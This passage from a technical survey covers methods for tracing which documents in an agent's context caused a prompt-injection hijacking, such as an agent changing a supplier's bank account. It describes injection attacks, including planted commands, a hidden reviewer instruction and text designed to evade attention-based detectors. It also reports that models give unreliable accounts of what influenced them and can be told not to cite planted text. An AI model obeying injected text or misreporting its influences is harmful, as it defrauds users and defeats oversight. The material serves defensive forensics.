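| Leave-one-out, groups first | 96 | 7.3 million | $15 |
| Leave-one-out | 1,024 | 212 million | $423 |
| ProxySPEX, smallest tested budget | 20,480 | 2.1 billion | $4,300 |
| SPEX | 38,400 | 4.0 billion | $8,000 |

Together, the savings made AttriBoT more than 300 times as fast as ordinary leave-one-out, with some loss of accuracy. At that speed, scoring the context took a thirtieth of the time needed to write the answer. But the tests used question answering, where a small model can usually recognise the sentence that contains the answer. A hijacked agent is a harder case because the small model may not be vulnerable to the same text. Alfageeh and colleagues' experiments with shortened prompts showed that text sufficient for one model may not work on another.

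Deleting groups first also relies on effects adding up, but they don't add up when culprits are redundant. If two copies of a culprit are in the same group, deleting the group has a large effect but deleting either copy alone has none. If they are in different groups, neither group appears to matter, and the search may discard both.

### A number of calls that does not grow with the context

In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues published a stronger theoretical result about leave-one-out. Their algorithm estimates every item's value to within an error proportional to *ε*, using a number of model calls that does not depend on the number of items. For a 99% chance of success, the number of calls grows in proportion to √(log(1/*ε*))/*ε*, so halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of calls.

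The method treats deleting an item as fading it out gradually. Let *φ*(*w*) be the log probability of the original output when each item *i* has faded by an amount *wᵢ*, from 0 (fully visible) to 1 (deleted). A single pass of backpropagation, the calculation used to train neural networks, computes how fast *φ* changes as each item begins to fade. Assuming that rate stays constant until the item is deleted gives a rough leave-one-out value for every item.

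The estimate is rough because the slope changes along the way. The first correction depends on a table *T* with an entry for every pair of items. For the incident, *T* has over a million entries, but leave-one-out needs only the diagonal ones, *Tᵢᵢ*. To estimate them all at once, the algorithm draws an independent random complex number *gⱼ* with an average of zero for each item. (Using complex numbers makes the same method work for higher-order corrections.) One call returns the sum of *Tᵢⱼgⱼ* over all *j*, for every item *i*. Multiplying the sum for item *i* by the complex conjugate of *gᵢ* gives *Tᵢᵢ* on average, because the contributions from other items average to zero.

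A single draw is noisy, so the algorithm averages several and discards the extremes. It then tests the items with the noisiest estimates by deleting them.

The guarantee requires *stability*, meaning that the higher-order corrections shrink quickly. A behaviour that switches on abruptly as a command becomes visible might not meet this condition. Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm that receives only these outputs and derivatives can succeed with substantially fewer calls in general. The bound does not cover algorithms that examine the model's internal calculations in other ways.

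The number of calls is independent of context length, but it can still be large. With the constants used in the proof, *ε* = 1/16 and a 5% chance of failure, the algorithm would need about 14,800 calls. The incident has only 1,024 items, so the algorithm would delete each one in turn. The constants are probably much larger than necessary, but in theory the benefit begins with many thousands of items, for example if the investigator scored each of the 204,800 tokens separately.

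The only experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and a context of 12 short passages, one of which stated that a coating turns blue when heated. The researchers directly measured the effect of deleting that passage and estimated the rest. The corrections shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires, and the new estimates varied less than those from an earlier technique. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that testing all 12 passages directly might be faster.

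To use the method, the investigator must also be able to fade items out by adjusting the model's attention and compute higher derivatives of the model's output, so a service that returns only text or token probabilities is not enough.

Even with full access and perfect estimates, leave-one-out is the wrong measure when several documents could each have caused the hijacking alone. If the context contained two copies of the form, the algorithm would correctly score each one close to zero, and the investigator could easily conclude that neither was responsible.

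### When the model already knows the answer

Training can make an item redundant, just as a second copy can. If a model already knows a fact, deleting the document that contains it has little effect on the model's output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues noted this possibility, and Trinh and colleagues tested it by teaching models the contents of some documents and comparing the documents' scores before and after.

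One study applied ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley to three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers built 1,987 multiple-choice questions about computer security, each with six passages of context. Three passages came from texts used for the models' extra training, and three came from texts the models had not seen.

The extra training changed which passages ranked highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which depend on the output's probability, generally fell. Training can also change a model in other ways, so some of the shift may be unrelated to knowledge of the passages.

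Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had already learned. Their best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. A low score therefore does not show whether a document was irrelevant or repeated what the model had already learned.

The study measured only useful passages that scored too low, but this error can also lead to innocent passages scoring too high. If the model would have produced the output anyway, every real effect is small, and the ranking depends largely on noise. A method that always reports five items will still do so, even if none of them had much effect. ContextCite is less prone to this because LASSO can give every item a score of zero, though that is not guaranteed. The control run without any items is a more direct check.

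In the incident, the agent could not have learned the new account number in training, so the number must have come from the context. But it may have learned from ordinary office text to update an account after receiving a notice of new bank details. The investigator should therefore score the digits of the account number separately from the start of the tool call. A document with a high score for the digits supplied the number, but it may not have influenced the agent's decision to update the account.

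## Can attention or the model's own account replace testing?

Every search described so far reruns the model and records how its output, or the probability of that output, changes. Reading the model's *attention weights*, which indicate how much each new token draws on earlier ones, could be quicker because the model already computes them as it writes. Asking the model which document it relied on would be easier still.

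### What an attention weight measures

A model computes attention in many parallel units called *heads*. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them in each of its 32 layers. For each new token, a head compares a *query* vector *q* with a *key* vector *uⱼ* for every earlier token *j*. If the vectors have *d* entries, the raw score is *βⱼ* = *q*·*uⱼ*/√*d*, and the attention weight is

*αⱼ* = e^(*βⱼ*) / Σᵢ e^(*βᵢ*).

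The attention weights in one head are positive and add up to 1. A large weight means the head takes a lot of information from a token, but it doesn't show what the rest of the model does with that information. An email warning the supplier agent against changes to bank details might receive a large weight even though it made the harmful call less likely.

The simplest way to score a document is to average the attention weights on its tokens over all heads, layers and output tokens, which takes one pass through the model. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note that this average worked well for some models and very badly for others. They also cite older studies in which researchers could often change these weights without much effect on the output.

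In their AttnTrace paper, Wang and colleagues identify two faults in the plain average. The first is noise from tokens that receive little attention. A few tokens, often full stops, receive most of a passage's attention, possibly because the model uses them to collect information about the sentence. The weights on the other tokens are less informative, but there are so many of them that they dilute the average. Suppose a culprit has 130 tokens, five with a weight of 0.01 and the rest with 0.0001, while every token of a harmless passage has 0.0003. The culprit's average is only 1.6 times as high, although its five strongest tokens each have 33 times the weight of any token in the harmless passage.

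The other fault is that attention scores are too low when several passages cause the hijacking. If two passages both contain an instruction to output "Hijacked!", the model's attention is split between them, and each gets a lower score than it would alone. Leave-one-out has a worse version of this problem, because its scores can drop to zero.

### Learning which heads to trust

Some attention heads indicate which text a model used better than others. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model listed the distances of three field goals in an American football game. One head gave high weights to those three numbers in the source text, while two others gave higher weights to unrelated words.

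Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), therefore gives each head its own coefficient. The score of item *i* is

*τᵢ* = Σ *θₕ* *Aₕ*(*i*),

where the sum runs over all heads, *Aₕ*(*i*) is the attention that head *h* gives to the item's tokens, averaged over the output, and *θₕ* is the head's coefficient. To learn the coefficients, the researchers deleted random halves of the sources in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and chose the values that best predicted the effect on the output's probability. This takes about 64,000 passes through the model, but only once per model. Scoring a new output then takes less than half the time of a single pass, even if the software has to recompute the weights.

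In tests on question answering and summarization, AT2 predicted the effects of deletions about as well as methods that run many ablations for every output. This is good evidence that attention contains usable information about causes, and it also shows that the information is easier to use after someone has run ablations to find which heads matter.

But the coefficients don't suit every case. On HotpotQA with five planted false documents, AT2's precision and recall were both 0.66, compared with 0.75 for the plain average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the useful heads vary with the task. AT2 also doesn't solve the problem of culprits that share attention.

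### How AttnTrace separates competing culprits

AttnTrace addresses noise by averaging only the *K* tokens of an item with the highest weights. To reduce competition between culprits, it repeats the calculation on random subsets of the context. Let *C*₁ to *C_B* be the subsets and *e*(*C_b*, *i*) the average weight of item *i*'s top *K* tokens when the model receives only subset *C_b*. The final score is

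*sᵢ* = (1/*B*) Σ *e*(*C_b*, *i*),

with the sum over the subsets that contain *i*. By default *K* = 5, *B* = 30, and each subset holds 40% of the items, so each item appears in about 12 subsets. With five culprits, a subset contains two on average. A given culprit is the only one present in about 13% of the subsets that contain it.

The formula divides by 30 regardless of how often an item was drawn. An item that happens to appear in 15 subsets therefore scores 25% higher than an equally influential one that appears in 12. Dividing by the actual number of appearances would remove this source of error.

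Wang and colleagues support the subsampling with a bound on the largest weight that any of *m* tokens can receive in one head:

*α*max ≤ 1 / (1 + (*m* − 1) e^(−*s*√(2*m*))).

*s* measures how much the tokens' keys differ, scaled by the length of the query. If the keys are identical, *s* = 0 and no token can receive more than 1/*m* of the attention. Removing other tokens raises this limit, from 20% with five tokens to 50% with two.

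The bound is not very informative once the keys differ noticeably. At *s* = 0.5, the ceiling is 55% for five tokens, 51% for ten and 55% for twenty, and it then keeps rising. The proof also applies to any group of similar tokens, whether or not they influenced the output, so it explains why culprits' scores shrink but not why a high score should indicate a culprit. The measurements are more persuasive. When the researchers added false documents to a HotpotQA example and removed clean ones to keep the length constant, the largest weight on the false documents fell steadily.

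### Accuracy and cost

The table uses the same MuSiQue and HotpotQA tests as the earlier TracLLM comparison. RAGOrigin, a separate method for retrieval systems, scores each text independently.

| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue recall | Seconds | HotpotQA precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
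| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| RAGOrigin | 0.99 | 0.81 | 9.2 | 0.97 | 4.1 |

AttnTrace's recall on MuSiQue is close to the maximum of about 0.82 for any method that reports five passages. It was more accurate than TracLLM on both datasets and took about a seventeenth of the time. On another model, Qwen-2-7B, AttnTrace kept a clear lead on false documents, but on MuSiQue AttnTrace, TracLLM and testing each passage alone all had a precision of 0.93 or 0.94.

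On the planted pairs that work only together, AttnTrace and TracLLM both had a recall of 0.98 for instructions, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM took 389. For false information, AttnTrace's recall was 0.99 and TracLLM's was 0.91. When Wang and colleagues split single instructions into four parts and scattered them through the context, AttnTrace had a recall of 0.87 on MuSiQue, compared with 0.37 for RAGOrigin. So independent scoring is enough when each text works alone, but AttnTrace is worth the extra time when texts have to act together.

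AttnTrace runs the model on 30 subsets, each holding 40% of the context, which amounts to 12 full readings. For the supplier incident, each run is 83,800 tokens, and the total is about 2.5 million. TracLLM's search with Shapley values would take about 20 times as many. For a single culprit, halving takes fewer tokens than AttnTrace. Halving by inclusion needs only 224,600 if the behaviour is reliable, and alternating between halves takes about 1.4 million even at a behaviour rate of 30%. AttnTrace's advantages are that all 30 runs can take place at once and that a low behaviour rate doesn't matter, because the software appends the agent's original output to each subset instead of waiting for the agent to misbehave again.

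Llama-3.1-8B accepts up to 128,000 tokens, so subsampling also makes it possible to process the incident's 206,800 tokens in subsets that fit. Memory may still be a problem. On a 30,000-token context, the plain average used 74.8 gigabytes and AttnTrace used 39.9. These figures fit a simple estimate of 16 gigabytes for the model plus 2 for every thousand tokens it reads. By that estimate, one of the incident's subsets would need more than 180 gigabytes. Software that computes attention weights only for the output tokens would need much less.

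### Reading another model's output

Companies that sell access to their models rarely reveal attention weights. If the agent runs on such a model, the investigator can give the agent's context and output to an open *stand-in model* and read the stand-in's attention weights instead.

Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B in this way to trace the outputs of eight closed or very large models. With three planted instructions and five reported passages, it traced GPT-5's outputs with a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.92. These figures imply about 3.7 malicious passages per document, so no list of five could have had a precision above 0.74. The results were almost the same when Llama traced its own outputs (0.69 and 0.93). Deleting the reported passages reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero, which confirms that the lists contained what had influenced the model.

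But these attacks are easy for a stand-in to trace. Each planted instruction repeats the user's question and spells out the answer that the model later gives, so a small model can connect the two without reproducing how GPT-5 came to follow the instruction. A subtler attack may leave no such overlap. For example, a few dozen demonstrations might lead an agent to update accounts without asking, even though none of them contains the new account number. Like the smaller models in AttriBoT, the stand-in may also respond to different texts than the original model does. If the context contains two commands with the same wording and the original model followed only the one in the tool result, the stand-in's weights can't reliably show which one it was.

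Wang and colleagues also traced a real paper that contained a hidden instruction to reviewers. GPT-4o-mini wrote a review that strongly recommended acceptance, and Llama-3.1-8B then scored the 18,350-word paper in 100-word segments. The scoring took 36 seconds and ranked the segment with the instruction first. A conference organiser could use this ranking to decide where to look, but would need a second review of the paper without that segment to learn whether the instruction changed the verdict.

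A test by Tang and colleagues on conversations between agents and customers gave less favourable results. Small open models read transcripts written by GPT-4.1, and the researchers compared the links found between messages with an annotated map of where each piece of information came from. With Llama-3.1-8B and a single round of attribution, AttnTrace scored 14.7 out of 100 for finding the right links, below the plain average's 20.3, though it found more of the original sources (36% against 19%). The methods ranked in the same order when each model read transcripts it had written itself, so using small models to read GPT-4.1's transcripts does not seem to be the main reason for the low scores. However, the annotations came mostly from language models, and they record where information appeared rather than what deleting it would change.

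### Attribution as a filter for detectors

Detectors of malicious instructions often fail on long inputs. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested several leading defences on eight models and found that the defences failed systematically in long contexts, where the injected text is only a small part of the input. One remedy is to find the passages that seem to have influenced the output and run the detector on those alone.

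Wang and colleagues gave detectors the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest. Using these passages, DataSentinel flagged 6% of clean long documents, down from 100%, but it missed up to 21% of attacked ones, depending on the attack.

The second detector already uses attention. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2025) found that certain heads shift their attention from the developer's instruction to an injected one, and it uses this shift to detect injections. On the basic attack, filtering with AttnTrace cut the share of attacks the detector missed from 64% to 21% and false alarms on clean documents from 13% to 6%.

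The filter doesn't help a detector recognise false statements or ordinary-looking demonstrations, so the investigator should keep the ranking as well as the detector's verdict.

### Can an attacker hide from attention?

An attacker who knows the method could try to write text that controls the output while receiving little attention. Wang and colleagues simulated this with computer-optimised text, and made the attacker's task easier by having the defender read only one layer. The text still produced the attacker's answer in 94% to 98% of cases, and AttnTrace ranked it first in all of those cases. The optimiser could not reduce the attention the text received to the level of ordinary passages without losing control of the output.

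This evidence is encouraging but limited. The test covered 50 questions, with one malicious text after ten clean documents, so there was little other text to search. In the older studies, people changed attention weights without much effect on the output, which suggests that a better attack may exist.

### Asking the model which texts it used

In *self-citation*, the investigator numbers the passages and asks a model which ones support the output. This takes one extra request. In Wang and colleagues' TracLLM experiments, Llama-3.1-8B did this poorly, with a recall of 0.17 on MuSiQue, while GPT-4o reached 0.60. On the false HotpotQA documents, GPT-4o had a precision and recall of 0.88, higher than TracLLM's 0.80.

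The difference between instructions and false facts makes sense. A passage stating that Tim Cook runs OpenAI supports the answer "Tim Cook" as a citation normally does, while a command to output "Tim Cook" may have caused the answer without supporting it.

Self-citation has a more basic weakness, which is that the model has to read the malicious text again in order to judge it. When the researchers added "Do not cite this passage" to the planted texts, GPT-4o's recall fell on all six datasets:

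| Dataset | Planted text | Recall | Recall with the request not to cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Instructions | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| NarrativeQA | Instructions | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| QMSum | Instructions | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| NQ | False facts | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | False facts | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| MS-MARCO | False facts | 0.78 | 0.37 |

A person might notice a passage that contains such a request, because the request itself is suspicious. But an investigator who looks only at the citations would miss at least half of the planted texts in most of these datasets.

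Newer models' accounts of what influenced their answers are also unreliable, even without an attacker. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven leading models factual questions together with a user's suggested answer, and had them end each reply by naming the information they had relied on. To check these statements, they removed the suggestion and asked each question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer at most once without it.

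Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two credited suggestions more freely, including ones that had made no difference:

| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |

The average of a model's accuracy on influential suggestions and its accuracy on non-influential ones was between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. Each prompt contained only one short suggestion, so identifying one influential item among 1,024 is presumably harder.

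Training can make these statements more accurate. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the results of such removal tests, and Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The improvement depended on the kind of source. For notes in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, accuracy rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. When two sources disagreed and another AI's answer was the influential one, the trained Qwen models credited it in only 8% to 9% of cases, which is a concern for agents that read one another's output.

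The model's reasoning may reveal more than its answer. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, the reasoning reached an accuracy of 0.74, but the final statement's accuracy stayed at 0.50. An investigator with access to the agent's reasoning should search it for mentions of a document, although a missing mention doesn't prove that the document had no influence. For important decisions, Zhou and colleagues recommend reading the model's statement and also rerunning the model without each piece of information in turn.

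Zhou and colleagues count an item as influential only if removing it changes the answer. Like leave-one-out, even a perfectly trained model would therefore miss items that could each cause the same answer alone.

### Gradients and misplaced saliency

A *gradient* measures how quickly the output's probability changes when the numbers representing a token change slightly. One backward pass through the model gives this value for every token in the context, and researchers call these values *saliency* scores. But a tiny change to a token's numbers may have a very different effect from deleting the token.

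In the TracLLM comparison, gradients had a precision of 0.06 on MuSiQue, where picking five passages at random would give about 0.05. On HotpotQA, gradients' precision was 0.33 with Llama-3.1-8B but 0.03 with Qwen-2-7B.

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested gradients, AT2 and several other methods on a simpler problem. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in unrelated text and asked the model for the password. A good method should give nearly all of its score to the hidden sentence, the question and the system prompt. When the text was 10,000 tokens long, all six existing methods gave more than 90% of the score to irrelevant tokens.

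This is less of a problem than it sounds for an investigator who only needs a ranking. The relevant text made up 0.72% of the input, so thousands of tiny scores on irrelevant tokens can add up to most of the total even if each relevant token scores much higher. The last column below is calculated from the published shares for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Share of the score on relevant text | Average score of a relevant token, relative to an irrelevant one |
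|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| Gradient size | 1.2% | 1.6 |
| AT2 | 5.6% | 8.2 |
| Attention bias optimisation | 15.4% | 25 |

The last method, Zhang and colleagues' own, adds an adjustable bonus to each token's raw attention score and searches for the bonuses that make the output most likely, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. The test also counts score assigned to the question and the system prompt as correct, so a good result doesn't guarantee that the hidden sentence ranks first.

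In a more direct test of the rankings, the researchers pruned the 90% of tokens with the lowest scores and had Qwen3-14B answer questions from the rest. It answered 65% correctly with their own method's ranking, 56% with AT2's, 41% with gradients and 4% when every token had the same score. Even gradients therefore contain some information about which text matters, but AT2 is more accurate and runs about eight times as fast as a backward pass.

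### Which scores can rank suspects

When the model's internals are accessible, AttnTrace is the method best supported by evidence for ranking suspects, particularly if several documents may have acted together. AT2 is reasonable for a quick first look if someone has already trained its coefficients for that model. For a closed model, an open stand-in model can help when the suspicious output repeats words or numbers from the context. A strong model's citations are worth having as a second list of suspects because they take only one request. Gradients offer little that attention doesn't provide more accurately.

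None of these scores measures whether the agent would still misbehave if a document were removed. In the incident, AttnTrace would append the harmful tool call to every subset, including those in which the agent would not have made the call. The form, the supplier's genuine notice and the command in white type might all rank highly because they contain the new account number. The email that asked staff to use the form doesn't contain the number, so it might rank much lower even if the agent would have done nothing without it.

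Scores should therefore be used only to decide which documents to test first, never to rule one out. A short run with only the five highest-ranked items uses 3,000 input tokens, and a long run with everything except those five uses 205,800. If the agent changes the account number in the short run but not in the long one, the five contain a cause, and further runs on combinations of them can narrow it down. If the agent normally changes the number in 30% of runs, it takes 13 long runs without a change to show that deleting the five items stopped it. Together, those 13 runs use slightly more tokens than AttnTrace needs to produce the ranking.

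## What if the document acted many steps before the harm?

Every search so far has tested items in the context that the agent saw just before it did something wrong. But an agent builds that context as it works, and what it reads early affects what it does and reads later. Suppose the supplier agent collected its 1,024 items through 32 tool calls, each returning 32 items, and the third result included an email about the supplier's new bank. The agent then wrote itself a note, "update the bank details before finishing", and acted on it after the last call.

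If the investigator deletes only the email from the final context, the note remains and the agent will probably still change the account number. An investigator who relied on this removal test would rule out the email, although the agent would never have written the note without it. Without the email, the agent might also have opened different files, in which case much of the recorded context would never have existed.

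### Editing the record or running the agent again

The investigator can edit the recorded context and ask the agent only for its next action. Alternatively, they can remove the email at the moment it arrives and let the agent carry on from there, with new actions and new tool results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, separate the direct effect, which the first experiment measures, from the total effect, which needs the second:

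direct effect = *b*(1, *m*) − *b*(0, *m*)

total effect = *B*(1) − *B*(0)

The 1 or 0 shows whether the email is present, and *m* is everything recorded after it. *b* is the behaviour rate for the next action alone, and *B* is the rate when the agent runs forward from the email's arrival. Suppose the email leads the agent to write the note in 30% of runs, and the agent always obeys the note. The incident's record already contains the note, so *b* is 100% with or without the email, and the direct effect is zero. The total effect is 30 percentage points.

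Editing the record is cheap and safe, because one test uses about 206,600 input tokens ($0.41 at the earlier price) and doesn't need to run any tools. But it can miss the document responsible, as it misses the email here. It can also give a false positive, since the behaviour may stop only because the edited record no longer makes sense, for example when it still contains the agent's reply to a deleted email.

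Running the agent forward measures what the investigator usually wants to know, but it costs more. The agent makes 33 decisions, each with a longer context than the last, and together they take 3.4 million input tokens, which cost $6.89. Caching cuts the new tokens to about 206,800, since each context begins with the previous one. If the behaviour occurs in 30% of runs, it would take 13 clean runs to show that removing the email works, and these would cost about $90 without caching.

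The larger problem is that once the agent departs from the recorded run, it makes tool calls whose replies aren't in the log. The investigator therefore needs a working copy of the mailbox, files and accounts database as they were at the time.

Restoring an old state exactly is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from each with a fixed script instead of a model. Restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies always agreed with one another and the final task result was the same throughout, so neither comparing copies nor checking the outcome alone would have exposed the problem. The snapshots had left out the position in the random-number sequence, and saving it removed every difference.

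Reruns need a control as well, because an agent that gets a second chance may avoid the mistake without help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restores the state before a chosen step, replaces one action and lets the same agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action and subtracts that success rate from the first. The study kept only failures that the agent rarely recovered from by itself (3.5% of the time on average). In the supplier incident, 70% of reruns starting at the email's arrival would end well even if nothing were changed.

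### Redrawing one decision at a time

An investigator who doesn't yet suspect any document can first look for the decision that settled the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, June 2026) describes a method for this. It keeps the recorded actions before a chosen step, has the same model make that step's decision again, and runs the agent forward many times. This gives a failure rate with a confidence interval, which the software compares with the original outcome.

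The size of the change doesn't identify the decisive step, because redrawing an early decision also redraws every later one. An irrelevant first step can therefore appear to matter. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which a new decision still rescues the run, judged by whether the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. With 20 reruns per decision, the supplier incident might give these invented results:

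| Decision redrawn | Runs in which the account changes |
|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | 6 of 20 |
| Write the note, just after reading the email | 6 of 20 |
| Look up the next invoice | 20 of 20 |
| Edit the account number | 20 of 20 |

The agent committed to the harmful action when it wrote the note, so the investigator can search the context the agent had at that point for what caused the note. After three tool results, that context holds 96 items instead of 1,024, so repeated halving takes at most seven reliable tests.

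Redrawing all 33 decisions 20 times each would take 660 runs and about 1.6 billion input tokens without caching. Repeatedly halving the range of decisions should work here too, because redrawing any decision before the decisive one will usually let some runs avoid the harm, while redrawing a later one won't. Finding the boundary this way means redrawing about six decisions, which takes at most 120 runs.

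The rule relies on the agent sometimes choosing differently when a decision is redrawn. If the email hijacked the agent every time, redrawing any decision made after reading it would not prevent the harm, and the rule would select an earlier decision, such as opening the mailbox. Replacing the tool result that contains the email would reveal the email's role. Shah's software can do this, but it is a separate operation from redrawing decisions.

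When two decisions cause a failure only together, Shah divides the credit with Shapley values. The software holds some decisions at their recorded values, redraws the rest, and measures how much each held decision raises the failure rate. In Shah's example, the failure rate is 0.09 when the model redraws both decisions, which implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time. Holding one bad decision raises the rate to 0.30, and holding both raises it to 1. Each decision's exact share is therefore

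½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455.

The software estimated effects of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two decisions, and about zero for a third, irrelevant decision. Testing one step at a time would have given the two decisions 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect of 0.91.

In very small tests, Shah validated the method on artificial three-step processes with known causes and demonstrated it on a customer-support agent with simulated tools. The method does not cover tools with real side effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Shah names a measure of how faithfully replay reproduces the agent's actions but reports no figure for it. The method is a sensible design for an experiment, but nobody has yet shown how well it finds the decisive step in a long, real agent run.

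### How often can a model find the faulty step?

Having another model read the log takes much less compute than rerunning the agent. The usual test of this approach is Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs in which experts marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in the original tests, the best automated methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. A method published later in 2025 identified the exact step 36.2% of the time.

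The collection has 126 fairly short, software-generated runs and 58 longer ones from hand-built systems. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the original GPT-4o results for each part. GPT-4o's best score on the short runs was below random guessing. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on or displayed it, then to judge imagined repairs without running them. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets a model open and search the log itself.

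| Method | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, best 2025 prompt for each part | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues, best model for each part | 51.6% | 31.0% |
| Raj and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 51.6% | not tested |

Accuracy has roughly tripled since 2025, but the best methods still miss about half of the faulty steps in short runs and two thirds in longer ones. Using a newer model isn't enough by itself. In *ReCast* (2026), three recent models that judged each log step by step scored between about 11% and 32% on Who&When and a similar collection.

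Very long logs remain difficult. Raj and colleagues' best result was 24% for locating the earliest harmful error in research runs with a median of 39,000 tokens, and 21% for identifying both the location and type of error in runs with a median of 100,000. Prompting the model over several turns to look for evidence it hadn't examined improved both results. On the short Who&When runs, the same prompting lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 51.6% to 43.7%, probably because the model had already read everything and replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

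Expert labels are also a weak standard, since several different corrections might have saved the same run. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always blaming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test collections. Their own benchmark instead counts a diagnosis as good if the proposed action rescues the run. On 62 failures averaging 66 steps, the best of 13 recent models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control, but five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. These results come from a simulated shop back office that behaves identically on every replay, unlike a company's live systems.

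### From the faulty step to the text behind it

None of those scores measures whether a method can find the email. The faulty step in the supplier incident is the agent's decision to write the note, so a method that identified that step would get full marks without finding the email. To prevent a repeat, the company also needs to know what the agent had read before writing the note.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark closer to that question. It contains 1,351 agent runs, 532 of which end in an unsafe action. Each run has a label for the one earlier component most responsible, such as a user's instruction, a tool result or a stored memory. Language models drafted the labels, and people reviewed them.

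Leave-one-out ranked the labelled component first in 54% of the unsafe runs. The rate was 85% when that component came immediately before the action but only 37% when anything stood between them. The runs are short compared with the incident, averaging 7 to 22 components depending on the group.

Some unsafe runs also have labels for the intermediate steps. The three components that leave-one-out ranked highest included 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out the harmful action, but only 21% to 29% of the earlier steps through which the attack had spread. We would expect this from the supplier example, because in a frozen record the steps nearest the harm already contain what the agent needs, so deleting the earlier text changes little.

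The right answer also depends on what the investigator asks about an action. In an example from Liu and colleagues' benchmark of agent actions, an airline's policy explains why an agent cancelled a booking, while the customer's message explains which booking it cancelled. Their method combined rankings from three small open models. On 1,041 such questions, it identified the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best large model they tried.

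That method uses gradients, which did badly at finding planted passages in the earlier comparison. Here, the software compares the real action with a version that lacks the relevant detail, and measures which parts of the history affect the choice. With one 2-billion-parameter model, this ranked the source first in 57% of cases, against 32% for leave-one-out, but with another, leave-one-out led by 45% to 38%. The benchmark's labels record where information came from in the visible history, so even a correct answer needs to be tested by removing the source and checking whether the action changes.

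### Tracing a conversation backwards

Tokengeist applies an attribution method repeatedly. It scores earlier messages for their influence on the text in question and keeps up to three. If one of them is the agent's own message, Tokengeist scores the messages before that one in the same way, and so on for up to eight levels. It stops at messages from the user or developer. When it reaches a tool result, it moves to the call that requested the result and looks for the source of the call's details.

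In an airline example, an agent told a customer that travel insurance would cover a full refund. A single round of attribution gave the highest score to a cancellation message that had nothing in it about insurance. The repeated search led first to the agent's earlier decision that the customer was eligible, and then to the illness the customer had mentioned and the insurance entry in the booking.

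Tang and colleagues use the term *provenance collapse* for the failure of a single round of tracing, which credits the agent's restatement and gives almost no credit to the original source. On customer-service conversations, with two attention-based scoring methods, repeated tracing raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%. It also made the links between messages more accurate, so the gain didn't come merely from reporting more of the conversation.

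To find what hijacked an agent, the investigator should check every tool result along the trace rather than its ends. A planted email arrives in a tool result, but Tokengeist continues past it to the user's innocent request that led the agent to open the mailbox.

Tracing doesn't need a working copy of the company's systems. Tracing the incident would require explaining each of the agent's 33 decisions at most once and processing at most 3.4 million tokens in total. The results come from the same small models and model-written labels as the single-round tests described earlier, and the conversations included no memories from earlier sessions.

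### Does a tool call depend on untrusted text?

*AttriGuard* is a defence that tests a tool call before the agent carries it out. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, start from the idea that a legitimate call should mostly follow from the user's request, while outside documents supply the facts. They therefore ask the agent for the same decision again after rewriting the tool results so that they carry less authority:

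- Structured text that resembles a tool call becomes an ordinary sentence.
- "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent.
- At the strictest setting, "Payment to A is required" becomes a claim that the payment is relevant.

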